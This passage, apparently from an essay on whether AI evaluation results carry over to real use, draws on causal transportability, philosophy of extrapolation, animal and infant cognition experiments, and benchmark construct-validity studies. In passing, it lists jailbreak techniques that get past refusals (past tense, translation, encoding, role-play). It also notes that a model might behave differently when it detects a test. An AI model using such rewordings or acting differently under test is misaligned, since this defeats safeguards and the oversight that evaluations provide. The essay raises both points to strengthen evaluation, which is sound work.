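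It also matters why the mix differs. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York. If age affects how people respond and New Yorkers are older, the researchers can reweight the results by age. But suppose they have data only on language skills, which depend on age but do not affect the response.

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose the treatment works for 80% of younger people and 40% of older people. Los Angeles has equal numbers of each, and 90% of its younger people and 10% of its older people are fluent. The treatment therefore works there for 76% of fluent people, 44% of the others, and 60% overall. In New York, 70% of people are fluent, so reweighting by fluency gives an estimate of 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 44% = 66.4%.

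This figure is wrong under either obvious explanation of the difference in fluency. If New Yorkers have the same ages but learn the language more easily, the treatment works for 60% of them, exactly as in Los Angeles. If people of each age are as fluent as in Los Angeles, then 75% of New Yorkers must be younger, and the treatment works for 70%. The fluency records are the same in both cases, so researchers can choose between the explanations only if they know something about how the difference arose.

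Task length could mislead an evaluator in the same way. If long tasks are hard because they tend to involve unfamiliar software, then the system may do much better than the formula predicts in a workplace where tasks are long but the software is familiar.

### Marking where two environments differ

Pearl and Bareinboim developed a method for deciding when researchers can carry a result from one setting to another, a property they call transportability. Researchers begin with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences. They then add a marker, S, pointing to each variable whose causal process might differ between the two settings. By leaving out a marker, they claim that the variable's causal process is the same in both.

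In the model example, arrows run from task length and available tools to success. If users merely bring longer tasks, S points to task length, and the evaluator can reweight. If they also have different tools, she can still reweight, provided her test measured success for each combination of length and tools. But if something unmeasured changes how the model handles every task, S points directly to success, and she will need to observe some outcomes in the new setting, in addition to having the test results and a record of the users' tasks. In general, reweighting works when all the relevant differences between the settings act through a set of factors that the researchers have measured and the treatment does not affect.

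The method can also combine old and new evidence about different stages of one process. Suppose a drug affects heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol, and it lowers cholesterol by a different amount in a new population. Let *x* be taking the drug, *z* the cholesterol level and *y* heart disease, and let do(*x*) mean that an experimenter assigned the drug. If the populations differ only in how cholesterol responds to the drug, and no hidden factor influences both who takes it and their cholesterol, then

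*P*\*(*y*|do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y*|do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*|*x*).

The original trial gives the risk of heart disease at each cholesterol level. The researchers need only observe cholesterol among people in the new population who take the drug, without running a second trial or waiting for anyone to fall ill.

In 2012, Bareinboim and Pearl proved that their rules yield a formula for a causal effect whenever the diagram and the available data determine that effect. If the rules yield no formula, no other analysis of the same data can determine the effect without further assumptions.

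The diagram is the weak point, because drawing it requires a researcher to know, at least roughly, where two settings may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this demands more than drawing a diagram of one setting, but argue that researchers rely on such knowledge anyway. In their view, scientists prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because a list of possible problems sounds prudent, whereas an explicit assumption invites criticism. An evaluator who writes that test results "may not generalise" has listed a threat, but it would be more useful to say which processes she expects to stay the same.

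### Cartwright's capacities

A randomised trial shows that a treatment made a difference among the people in the trial. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2011) argues that to expect it to help elsewhere, we usually need a "capacity claim", meaning a claim that the treatment reliably promotes the outcome across a range of circumstances. For example, people test magnets in ideal conditions and then rely on them widely, and the Heimlich manoeuvre clears the airway of almost anyone who is choking.

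A capacity in this sense is a cause's stable contribution to an outcome. Other factors contribute too, so the capacity alone does not fix the outcome. For example, a magnet still pulls on a nail hammered into a plank, though the nail stays where it is. Cartwright therefore separates what has to be true for a trial's conclusion to hold in a new setting from the much larger body of knowledge needed to predict what will happen there.

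*The limitations of randomized controlled trials in predicting effectiveness* calls external validity "the wrong idea" and says capacities are almost always the right one, if there is a right one. That qualification matters because Cartwright claims that many methods in social science cannot succeed unless social causes have stable capacities, but does not claim that most of them do.

Safety training makes models refuse harmful requests in tests, and evaluators would like to establish whether it has a stable capacity to do so. If it did, it would also make refusals more common when someone rephrases the request. Kaur points to published attacks that get past refusals by putting the request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it, or presenting it as role-play. Training that teaches a model to refuse certain wordings could look very effective on a benchmark made of those wordings but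 have little effect elsewhere. Kaur proposes reporting how consistent a model is across rewordings and how well it resists kinds of attack that the developers held back.

### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers can check whether a cause's contribution is stable by testing it in many circumstances, but sometimes they can't test the circumstances they care about. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed this problem in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews with language models in mind in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. For example, researchers give a substance to rats because they aren't allowed to give it to people. To justify applying the results to people, they need to know that the two species are alike in the relevant respects. If they can learn this only by finding out how the substance affects people, the experiment on rats is unnecessary. Steel calls this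 the extrapolator's circle.

One could avoid the circle by assuming that results carry over unless there is reason to think otherwise. Trott, following Steel, notes that this policy would absurdly make extrapolation easier to justify the less we know about either population.

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the mechanism in the animal, identify the stages where the two species are most likely to differ, and compare only those. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on food. It causes liver cancer in rats but, in the experiments he describes, not in mice. Liver cancer was more common in people with more exposure, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer.

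Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, only mice detoxified the product very effectively. In rats, the product attached to DNA in liver cells, and those cells had unusually many mutations of a specific kind, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore a better guide to humans than the mouse. The researchers reached this conclusion without giving the poison to anyone or tracing the whole path to cancer in humans.

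Researchers can compare fewer stages if they choose a late one through which every effect of the cause has to pass. If exposure changes that stage in humans as it does in rats, then any differences at earlier stages have not blocked the effect, and researchers don't need to look for them.

This comparison supports only a limited conclusion. Russo (2009) reports in *Comparative process tracing* that Steel's theorem assumes no other pathway pushes the outcome the opposite way, and establishes that the cause promotes the effect in humans as long as some humans have an unblocked mechanism. It does not establish how many people will fall ill. An evaluator could use the same reasoning to show that a kind of failure seen in tests can also occur in use, but she would still need to estimate how often.

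Khosrowi doubts that process tracing avoids the circle when the aim is to predict. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and fallen ill, and the question was whether the poison had caused the illness. Someone planning to hand out mosquito nets where nobody has ever had one has no such record. The nets prevent malaria only if people hang them up properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing, but there are no local data on their use to compare. Khosrowi suggests studying the accessible parts. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, and they can ask residents what they would do with a free net, although people often predict their own behaviour badly.

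Russo instead questions whether comparing mechanisms is always necessary. Doctors apply the results of drug trials to new patients without tracing the mechanism in either group. This may be a mistake, as she says Steel might reply. But the patients in a trial and those outside it share most of their biology, so the doctors may be relying on a similarity they have good reason to accept without analysing it.

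### Conditions for language models

An evaluator about to release a model faces Khosrowi's predictive problem, since nobody has used the model yet. She has a great advantage over the toxicologist, who studies rats to learn about humans, because the model she tests has the same weights as the model people will use. Its surroundings differ: the requests, the tools, the instructions, and the people who act on its answers. She can copy some of these into the test, as Khosrowi's researchers could bring local mosquitoes into a laboratory. Her advantage shrinks when she relies on tests of an earlier model, because the weights have changed as well.

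A network can use different parts for different inputs, so the same weights do not guarantee the same processing. In particular, a model might respond to signs that it is being tested.

Kaur sets out three conditions for inferring from a test that a system will behave safely in use. The sample has to be large enough to detect the failures that matter, the test inputs have to represent the inputs in use, and good performance must not depend on the particular test items. To check how well two popular benchmarks represent ordinary requests, Kaur compared them with 9,089 queries from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. This counts less against the benchmarks because they imitate attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

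A general chatbot may have no settled mix of inputs for a benchmark to represent. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, observe that what a user types next depends on the model's last answer, the interface and the user's own choices. An evaluator can always write down a probability distribution over conversations, but future conversations may not follow it. They conclude that a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee when nobody can justify the link between the test conversations and the real ones.

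They want regulators to demand an explicit statement of the tasks, users, languages, tools and model versions that the evidence covers. They also insist that a successful trial supports only the combination of model, users and workflow that was tested. If doctors make better diagnoses with a model's help, the trial supports the use of that model by such doctors in that workflow. It does not show that the model could work alone, because the doctors may have been correcting its errors.

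Boundaries of this kind can also make extrapolation easier, because they let people fit the environment to the test. In 1993 and 1994, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting in the United States, needed rules for auctioning licences. Economists tried out several designs in laboratories, and the real auction in 1994 went as they had expected. Russo presents this as successful extrapolation. The commission could write the tested rules into the real auction, an option that toxicologists lack. A company does something similar when it limits a model to the tasks and tools in its evaluation, though this makes the product less useful.

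Releasing a model can change the environment it is used in. Steel's example is an irrigation scheme that allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year. At first almost everyone gained. But two crops required faster harvests, so landowners began renting machines, and the labourers lost wages. A forecast based on even a perfect description of the village before the scheme would have been wrong. Similarly, users who find that a model handles short tasks well may start giving it longer ones, which changes *P*\*(*z*) after the evaluator has measured it.

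Data from actual use can help correct a forecast, but only if someone records the right things. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the public records on self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars in California had to report their mileage and how often the automated system disengaged. The resulting rates do not rank the cars by safety, because each company chose its own routes and conditions. Federal crash reports omit mileage, so a company can look more dangerous just because it has more cars on the road.

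Even good records can be too short to show how often rare crashes happen. One study that Lin and colleagues discuss covered 7.14 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo, a robotaxi company. If a certain kind of crash never occurred over that distance, its rate could still be as high as one per 2.4 million miles, by the rule of three. Lin and colleagues report that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate differences in severe outcomes.

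### How much of the mechanism an evaluator needs

Each of these methods relies on something staying the same: the success rate on each kind of task, a process left unmarked in a diagram, the contribution of a cause, or a late stage in a chain. None requires a full account of how the system works. For example, Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for the drug holds regardless of how the drug chemically lowers cholesterol.

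An evaluator who knows what stays constant can even predict how a model will do on kinds of task she hasn't tested. Suppose the short tasks in the earlier example last five minutes and the long ones ninety, and every five minutes of work carries a 5% risk of a fatal error. The model then succeeds on 95% of the short tasks and 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, of the long ones, as it did in the test. It should succeed on 0.95³⁶, or about 16%, of three-hour tasks. The evaluator can make this prediction without knowing which components of the network cause the errors.

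The same two scores would fit a model that never makes such errors but loses track once a task produces more text than the model can process. If 60% of the ninety-minute tasks exceed that limit, nearly all the three-hour tasks might, and the success rate on those would be close to zero. To tell the explanations apart, the evaluator could test forty-five-minute tasks, where a constant risk would give a 63% success rate, or keep the length fixed and vary the amount of text. These are still behavioural tests, and they may be enough if she can run them on tasks like those the model is used for. If she can't, evidence about the mechanism becomes more valuable, because she needs another reason to think the pattern will continue.

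## What have studies of animals and infants shown about test conditions?

Psychologists who study animals and infants seldom know the mechanism behind a behaviour, and they can't ask their subjects about it. They therefore have to vary the test environment to find out which of its features a result depends on. Several famous findings did not hold when researchers did this, including some findings that an animal lacked a capacity.

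### A horse and his questioners

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Hans became famous for answering questions with taps of his hoof. He seemed to add, read, tell the time and name musical notes. Some observers suspected his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, of signalling to him, but Hans also answered when von Osten was away, and an official inquiry found no trickery. Testing Hans without his owner ruled out a dishonest trainer, but any questioner could still have been helping him without knowing it.

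The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested for that kind of help by comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it (*Clever Hans*, 1907). Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when he was shown a number card that no person could see, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. Hans gave the correct sum in 3 of 31 trials, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer.

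Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he couldn't. A test with smaller blinders shows how a weak control can mislead. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Hans was right in 72% of these trials, but in only 24% of the 25 in which he certainly could not see the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which gives a success rate of about 53% for unseen trials and suggests that Hans could answer without seeing anyone.

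Pfungst worked out what Hans was responding to by watching the questioners. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and he stopped. Pfungst then produced answers deliberately. He asked for 13 taps but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. When Pfungst merely lowered his head, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. An experimenter who can produce both the successes and the errors at will has much better evidence than one who has only shown that the animal sometimes fails.

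Von Osten believed that Hans could hear his inner speech, and he tested this by blocking the sound, for example with lined ear-muffs. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong with the sound blocked and 28 out of 28 right when it could get through. Pfungst repeated these tests and found that Hans could answer correctly with the sound blocked, or even when nobody had asked the question. Von Osten had probably given the horse different signals depending on the result he expected. Researchers now guard against this by "blinding" the person who handles the subject, so that this person doesn't know the answer or the condition.

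Hans's success had carried over to new questions, places and questioners because somebody who knew the answer was always in view. When that person was more than four and a half metres away, Hans got nothing right.

### Helpers, hinderers and a bounce

In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants of 6 and 10 months prefer characters who help others. The infants watched a wooden circle with plastic eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In some scenes another shape pushed it to the top, and in others a different shape pushed it down. When the experimenters offered infants the two shapes, most reached for the helper. To check that infants did not simply like upward movement, the researchers replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself, and the preference disappeared.

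Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed a rival explanation that this control could not exclude. In the original scenes, the climber bounced on reaching the top. A block that never moves by itself does not bounce, so the control had removed the bounce along with the goal. They restaged the scenes and varied when the climber bounced. Infants tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, even if it was the hinderer.

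Hamlin replied that the new scenes differed from hers in other ways. Her climber's eyes pointed up the hill throughout, but the pupils in Scarf's version were loose and often pointed down. Scarf's climber also moved at a steady speed and did not seem to struggle, so infants might not have realised that it wanted to reach the top. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) tested both sets of videos and then made new ones that separated gaze from bouncing.

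| Scenes | Climber's gaze | When the climber bounced | Infants choosing the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | After help | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | After hindrance | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | After both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, using the 2007 videos | Uphill | After help | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, using Scarf's videos | Loose | After help | 9 of 24 |
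| Hamlin, new videos | Uphill | Never | 19 of 25 |
| Hamlin, new videos | Loose | After help | 12 of 25 |

In Hamlin's experiments, infants preferred the helper when the climber looked uphill, with or without a bounce, and chose at random when it didn't. This supports Hamlin's explanation and counts against the bouncing one. But the first and fifth rows describe the same events and show different results, 75% and 38%. The difference might arise because Scarf's infants watched a live stage and Hamlin's watched a screen, or it might be due to chance in small groups.

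Larger replications have since undermined the finding that both sides were trying to explain. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone followed detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and kept the data from 567, of whom 49.34% chose the helper. With several hundred infants, the margin of error is only about five percentage points, so a preference as large as the one in Hamlin's own experiments would have been obvious.

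Infants may still be able to tell helpers from hinderers despite these results. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (July 2026), Woo, Tsang and Hamlin reported an online experiment in which one puppet returned a bear's dropped ball and another ran off with it. They measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for, and 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helper. The researchers also cite meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) that still find an overall preference for helpful characters when several failed replications are included.

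However, the preference they found was easily disrupted. In a second experiment, one puppet acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once. Infants looked longer at the more helpful puppet in one planned statistical analysis, but not in others. When the opposite action came first, they showed no preference. The evidence supports a claim about certain displays and measures, and extending that claim to a general capacity for judging character would be risky.

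The researchers in this dispute all relied on more than one experiment, and their precautions improved over time. Parents closed their eyes while infants chose, and the experimenters offering the puppets did not know which one had helped. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell presents the dispute as an example for AI researchers to follow, since she thinks they seldom design controls for rival explanations.

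### Chimpanzees who beg and chimpanzees who compete

A test can also make a capacity look absent. In *What Young Chimpanzees Know About Seeing* (1996), Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. The other might, for example, have a bucket over her head or wear a blindfold. The chimpanzees reliably chose a person facing them over one who had turned her back. In most of the other comparisons, they begged from both people about equally often, at least at first. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that the chimpanzees probably did not understand seeing as a mental state.

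In *Chimpanzees Know What Conspecifics Do and Do Not See* (2000), Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues put a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room that contained two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the high-ranking animal. Low-ranking chimpanzees, who usually lose such contests, went more often for the piece their rival could not see. They did so even when the experimenters released them first, before the rival's movements could guide them. The preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent.

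One explanation for the difference is that chimpanzees often compete for food but rarely have it handed to them by a helpful stranger. On this view, the begging test measured how well they understood an odd social arrangement, and its low scores were weak evidence about whether they understood seeing. The competitive test is also sensitive to how it is set up. Povinelli and a colleague failed to reproduce its result in 2002. Juliane Bräuer and colleagues, who succeeded in 2007, argued that the earlier attempt had placed the two pieces of food too close together for the animals to need a strategy.

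The success left open what the low-ranking animals understood. In *Chimpanzee Minds: Suspiciously Human?* (2003), Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk proposed that the animals might follow a rule such as "avoid food that a dominant animal has been facing". An animal that reasons about what its rival sees must use the same clues, namely where the rival's face points and what blocks its view. The two accounts therefore predict the same choices in any version of the test that varies only those clues, much as Townsend's parallel search predicts the same times as a serial one.

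*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019), by Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues, tested a prediction on which the rival explanations differed. The experiment used a screen that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned from close up that it was opaque, and others that they could see through it. All of them then watched a film in which someone stood behind such a screen while an object was moved. Only the apes who knew the screen as opaque tended to look towards the place where the person had last seen the object, as if they expected the person to search there. Both groups saw the same film, so a rule about faces and barriers would have led them to look in the same place. The apes seem to have drawn on their own experience of whether they could see through the screen, though one experiment on eye movements can't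 settle such an old dispute.

### Should the simpler explanation win by default?

Povinelli's position has a long history. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan argued that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do, a rule researchers call Morgan's canon. Today the "lower" explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal comes to link one event with another, or an action with its consequences.

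Supporters of the canon can point out that people are biased towards seeing human thoughts and feelings in other creatures. Mitchell gives the example of a monkey whose expression looks like a happy smile but signals terror. Applying the canon would also have led to the right conclusion about Hans.

Critics reply that it guards against crediting an animal with a capacity it lacks, but not against the opposite mistake of denying a capacity the animal has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes how researchers give the sceptical view special standing by calling it the "null hypothesis". In statistics, a null hypothesis has that standing because researchers can use the design of the experiment and the measured variability of the data to work out what to expect if the variable under study has no effect. They have no such calculation for the claim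 "It's only associative learning". The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss therefore argue that sceptics need to justify treating their own hypothesis as the default.

It is also unclear which explanation is simpler. A chimpanzee with no idea of seeing might need one rule for barriers, another for turned backs and a third for distance. Andrew Whiten, a psychologist at St Andrews, argued in the 1990s that it can be simpler to assume a single inner state that links many such clues to many responses. The canon ranks faculties from low to high, but an explanation that relies on a lower faculty may require more assumptions.

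People sometimes fail to check the lower explanation of an animal's behaviour because they like it too much, as happened with the *Sphex* wasp. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she comes out, drags it back, and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had made one wasp do this forty times. Dean Wooldridge, Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett wrote about the wasp and helped make it a standard example of an animal that looks intelligent but is a rigid automaton.

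In *The Sphex story* (2013), Fred Keijzer reviewed the original observations. Fabre had also found a colony where the wasps took the cricket straight in after it had been moved two or three times. Later observers, up to the last study in 1985, also got mixed results, and endless repetition was not the norm. Fabre had recorded what some wasps tended to do in one situation, but his successors took it to show a general incapacity in insects. For decades, hardly anyone who retold the story asked for the kind of controls that people would have demanded for a claim that wasps are intelligent.

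The canon is more useful as a reason to look for rival explanations than as a way of choosing between them. Pfungst won the argument about Hans by showing that the horse failed without unconscious signals and followed them even when they were wrong, not by pointing out that this explanation credited Hans with less ability. The bouncing hypothesis also credited infants with less ability than Hamlin's did, but it failed with her infants. Scarf and colleagues themselves accepted the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's guideline that anyone who explains infants' behaviour by sensory or motor processes must provide evidence for those processes.

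When the evidence remains balanced, the sensible default depends on how harmful each mistake would be. A psychologist delays a discovery by wrongly denying that chimpanzees understand seeing, but an evaluator might cause a serious accident by wrongly concluding that a model can't break into a computer network. The evaluator therefore has reason to lean towards assuming that the model has the ability, which is the opposite of Morgan's default.

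### Why the disputes last so long

Charles Beasley (2023), in *Towards a Mature Science of Other Minds*, argues that research on animal minds often gets stuck in a "validity cycle". Weak theories produce vague hypotheses, and researchers test these with methods whose results nobody can clearly interpret. Such results can't improve the theories, so the next experiments start from the same weak ones. Beasley finds signs of the cycle in research on whether animals understand other minds, remember particular events, plan flexibly or have a concept of death.

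Work on scrub jays illustrates how hard it is to identify what kind of memory an animal has. These birds hide food and later avoid looking for worms that have had time to rot, so they must keep track of what they hid, where, and how long ago. People can do this by recalling the event or by knowing the facts, as they know their own date of birth. More experiments of the same kind won't reveal which ability the jays have unless a theory of memory predicts how the two would differ in a bird's behaviour. Researchers therefore tend to write of "episodic-like" memory, a term that describes the result accurately and leaves the question open.

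The cycle affects replications too. Beasley holds that a failed replication is informative only if researchers adequately understand what caused the original effect. Otherwise they can't tell whether they have refuted the finding or left out something it needed. Hamlin first replied to Scarf by naming differences in gaze, speed and pushing that might have mattered. She then tested gaze, which gave later replicators a specific condition to reproduce. A defender who lists new differences after every failure, without testing any of them, makes the claim impossible to refute. Beasley's requirement may be too strict, though. When hundreds of infants in 37 laboratories show no preference, people who expected one wherever infants watch such scenes learn that they were wrong, even if they don't know why the replication failed.

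One remedy Beasley considers is to look for the "signature" of a capacity, a characteristic pattern across many results, and to put less weight on whether the subject passed. Hans's mistakes were such a signature. He gave one tap too many when the questioner's head moved slightly late, and one too few when it moved early. Sometimes he began an extra tap and drew his foot back before it landed, which spectators took for second thoughts. A horse that was counting would have had no reason to make errors that depended on when the questioner's head moved.

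Beasley also recommends breaking a capacity into dimensions, starting from simpler systems, and stating theories formally where the subject allows it. He sees most promise in combining all four remedies, but none of them would replace varying the test environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who held that explaining an action requires knowing what the animal would have done in specifiably different circumstances. Observation in the wild rarely shows this. Crows, for example, drop nuts on roads. To learn whether they are using cars as nutcrackers, someone has to compare their behaviour with and without approaching traffic, while allowing for the season and the distance to the nearest nut tree. But laboratories create odd circumstances too. Captive apes point and use tools in ways that their wild relatives do not, so a capacity found in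 one group may be missing in the other.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Even a simple system with a strong theory behind it still needs testing under varied conditions. A cluster of about thirty nerve cells drives the muscles of a crab's or lobster's stomach in a steady three-part rhythm. Biologists know which cells connect to which and can write equations for the currents in each. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder used such equations to simulate more than 20 million versions of the circuit, varying the cells' properties and the connections' strengths. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real animals. Some of these had very different settings, and a strong connection in one version had the same effect as a strong current in another.

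A recording of the rhythm is therefore little help in working out which settings an individual animal has. Every version works, but warming speeds up some currents and connections more than others, so two circuits that reach the same balance with different settings may not both keep it when the temperature changes.

In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012), Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues tested how temperature affects a rhythmic circuit taken from crabs. Between 11 and 23 °C, the rhythm sped up as the temperature rose, but the cells kept firing in the same order and at the same points in the cycle, with little difference between animals. Above 23 °C, the circuits began to differ from one another, and at more extreme temperatures they lost the rhythm, though it returned when they cooled. Recordings at a dozen temperatures between 11 and 23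 °C would not have shown which circuits would fail first.

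## What does passing a test show about a neural network?

Like the crabs' circuits, neural networks with equal test scores can differ inside and behave differently in new conditions. An evaluator therefore needs some reason to think that a high score came from the capacity she meant to measure and not from a shortcut, a strategy that succeeds in the test environment without that capacity. Clever Hans, for example, succeeded by watching people's heads.

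### Tying a score to a capacity

Nobody can observe reasoning ability directly, but a theory of it might predict that people who do well on one reasoning test will do well on others, and fairly well on tests of working memory. It might also predict that emotional intelligence will make little difference to their reasoning scores. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called a set of predicted relations like this a "nomological network". On their account, a test has construct validity if its scores relate to other measures as the network predicts.

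In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) recommends the same approach for language models, with researchers writing down the network before building any benchmark. For reasoning, he would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which divides reasoning into narrower tasks such as continuing a sequence or drawing a deduction. Researchers would then build a benchmark for each task, check that independently built benchmarks of the same task agree, and combine the results into a reasoning score. Finally, they would check across many models that this score correlates with the scores it should (convergent validity) and not with those it shouldn't (discriminant validity).

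If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the benchmarks or the underlying theory of human abilities may be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. He accepts that the theory may need revising for language models.

In 2004 the psychologist Denny Borsboom set a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. He wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for language models. Researchers who study the insides of networks have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers, and nothing comparable for reasoning.

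He is right that few evaluators could meet Borsboom's standard today, but meeting it would help more than a correlation does in predicting behaviour in new environments. Suppose models that do well on mathematics benchmarks also do well on legal ones. If one mechanism produces both results, the correlation should hold for any new model that has the mechanism. But the same correlation could exist only because developers have so far trained their models on both subjects, and then it may disappear when someone trains a model on mathematics alone.

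### How many capacities do the scores reveal?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how many separate capacities a large set of scores gives evidence for. He used the results of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. Models that did well on one group tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64.

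The standard tool for such data is factor analysis, which assumes that

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* is the list of a model's 19 scores, *f* is a shorter list of its hidden capacities, *L* gives how strongly each score depends on each capacity, and *e* is the error specific to each score. When Kearns fitted this equation, a single factor accounted for 72% of the scores' shared variation. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and called it "artificial general ability". Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected model size, since larger models do better on almost everything. After he removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

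He then revised the analysis to let a model's size influence its capacities, and replaced each score *s* with a quantity based on log[(*s* − *c*)/(1 − *s*)], where *c* is the score a model would get by guessing. This stretches the scale near the top. If *c* is zero, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

Two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. A third accounted for 14% and resembled a smaller factor from the first analysis. The first factor was strongest in tasks such as counting objects and reading facts from a table. The second was strongest in tasks that require common sense or recognizing sarcasm. The third appeared mainly in the largest models and was strongest in tasks that require keeping track of changes over several steps.

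Kearns's figures suggest that most of the change in his results came from the choice of scale. He concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by ignoring size, but he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) when he rescaled the scores and left size out. So an evaluator's count of the capacities a benchmark measures depends partly on how she scales the scores.

Prediction is a better test of whether such capacities are real. Kearns hid one group of questions at a time, estimated each model's capacities from the other 18 groups, and predicted the scores of the best-performing fifth of models on the hidden group. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone. A rival method that also summarises the other scores had an error of 1.47, but the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.637). Knowing how models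 do on related tasks therefore helps to predict how they will do on a new one, but these results don't show that Kearns's three capacities predict better than another summary of the scores.

The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because public collections contain many slightly altered copies of the same model. Earlier researchers who used the same source narrowed 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

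*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) studies 56 benchmarks and checks, two at a time, whether they measure different abilities. It fits the AI models' answers in two ways, one assuming a single ability behind both benchmarks and the other assuming a separate ability for each, then compares how well each fit predicts which answers are correct. If assuming separate abilities does not improve the predictions, the scores give no reason to think that the two benchmarks measure different things, even if their names suggest otherwise.

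All these methods compare models with one another, so they can't show how any one model arrives at its answers. If every model in the sample used the same shortcut on two benchmarks, the scores would agree perfectly.

### Changing the alphabet

Researchers can look for a shortcut by altering a test so that the intended method still works but the suspected shortcut does not. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020, matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. Some of the problems used strings of letters. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", the solver has to make the same change to "pqrs".

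A model might answer "pqrt" because it grasps the idea of moving the last letter one step along, or because it saw so many alphabetical sequences in training that "pqrt" is a familiar continuation. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell invented new alphabets to distinguish these possibilities. If *d* and *x* trade places, "abc" changes to "abx", and the same change turns "bcx" into "bce". Other versions replaced the letters with symbols such as %. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people did about as well with the new alphabets as with the usual one, while GPT-3 and its successors did substantially worse.

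This shows that the original scores depended on the familiar alphabet, at least for those early models, but the models may still have had some grasp of analogy. Webb and his colleagues replied in 2024 that the new problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it was able to run code. The altered test stopped models from relying on the familiar alphabet, but a model that could reason by analogy might still fail it by miscounting.

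### Right grids, unintended rules

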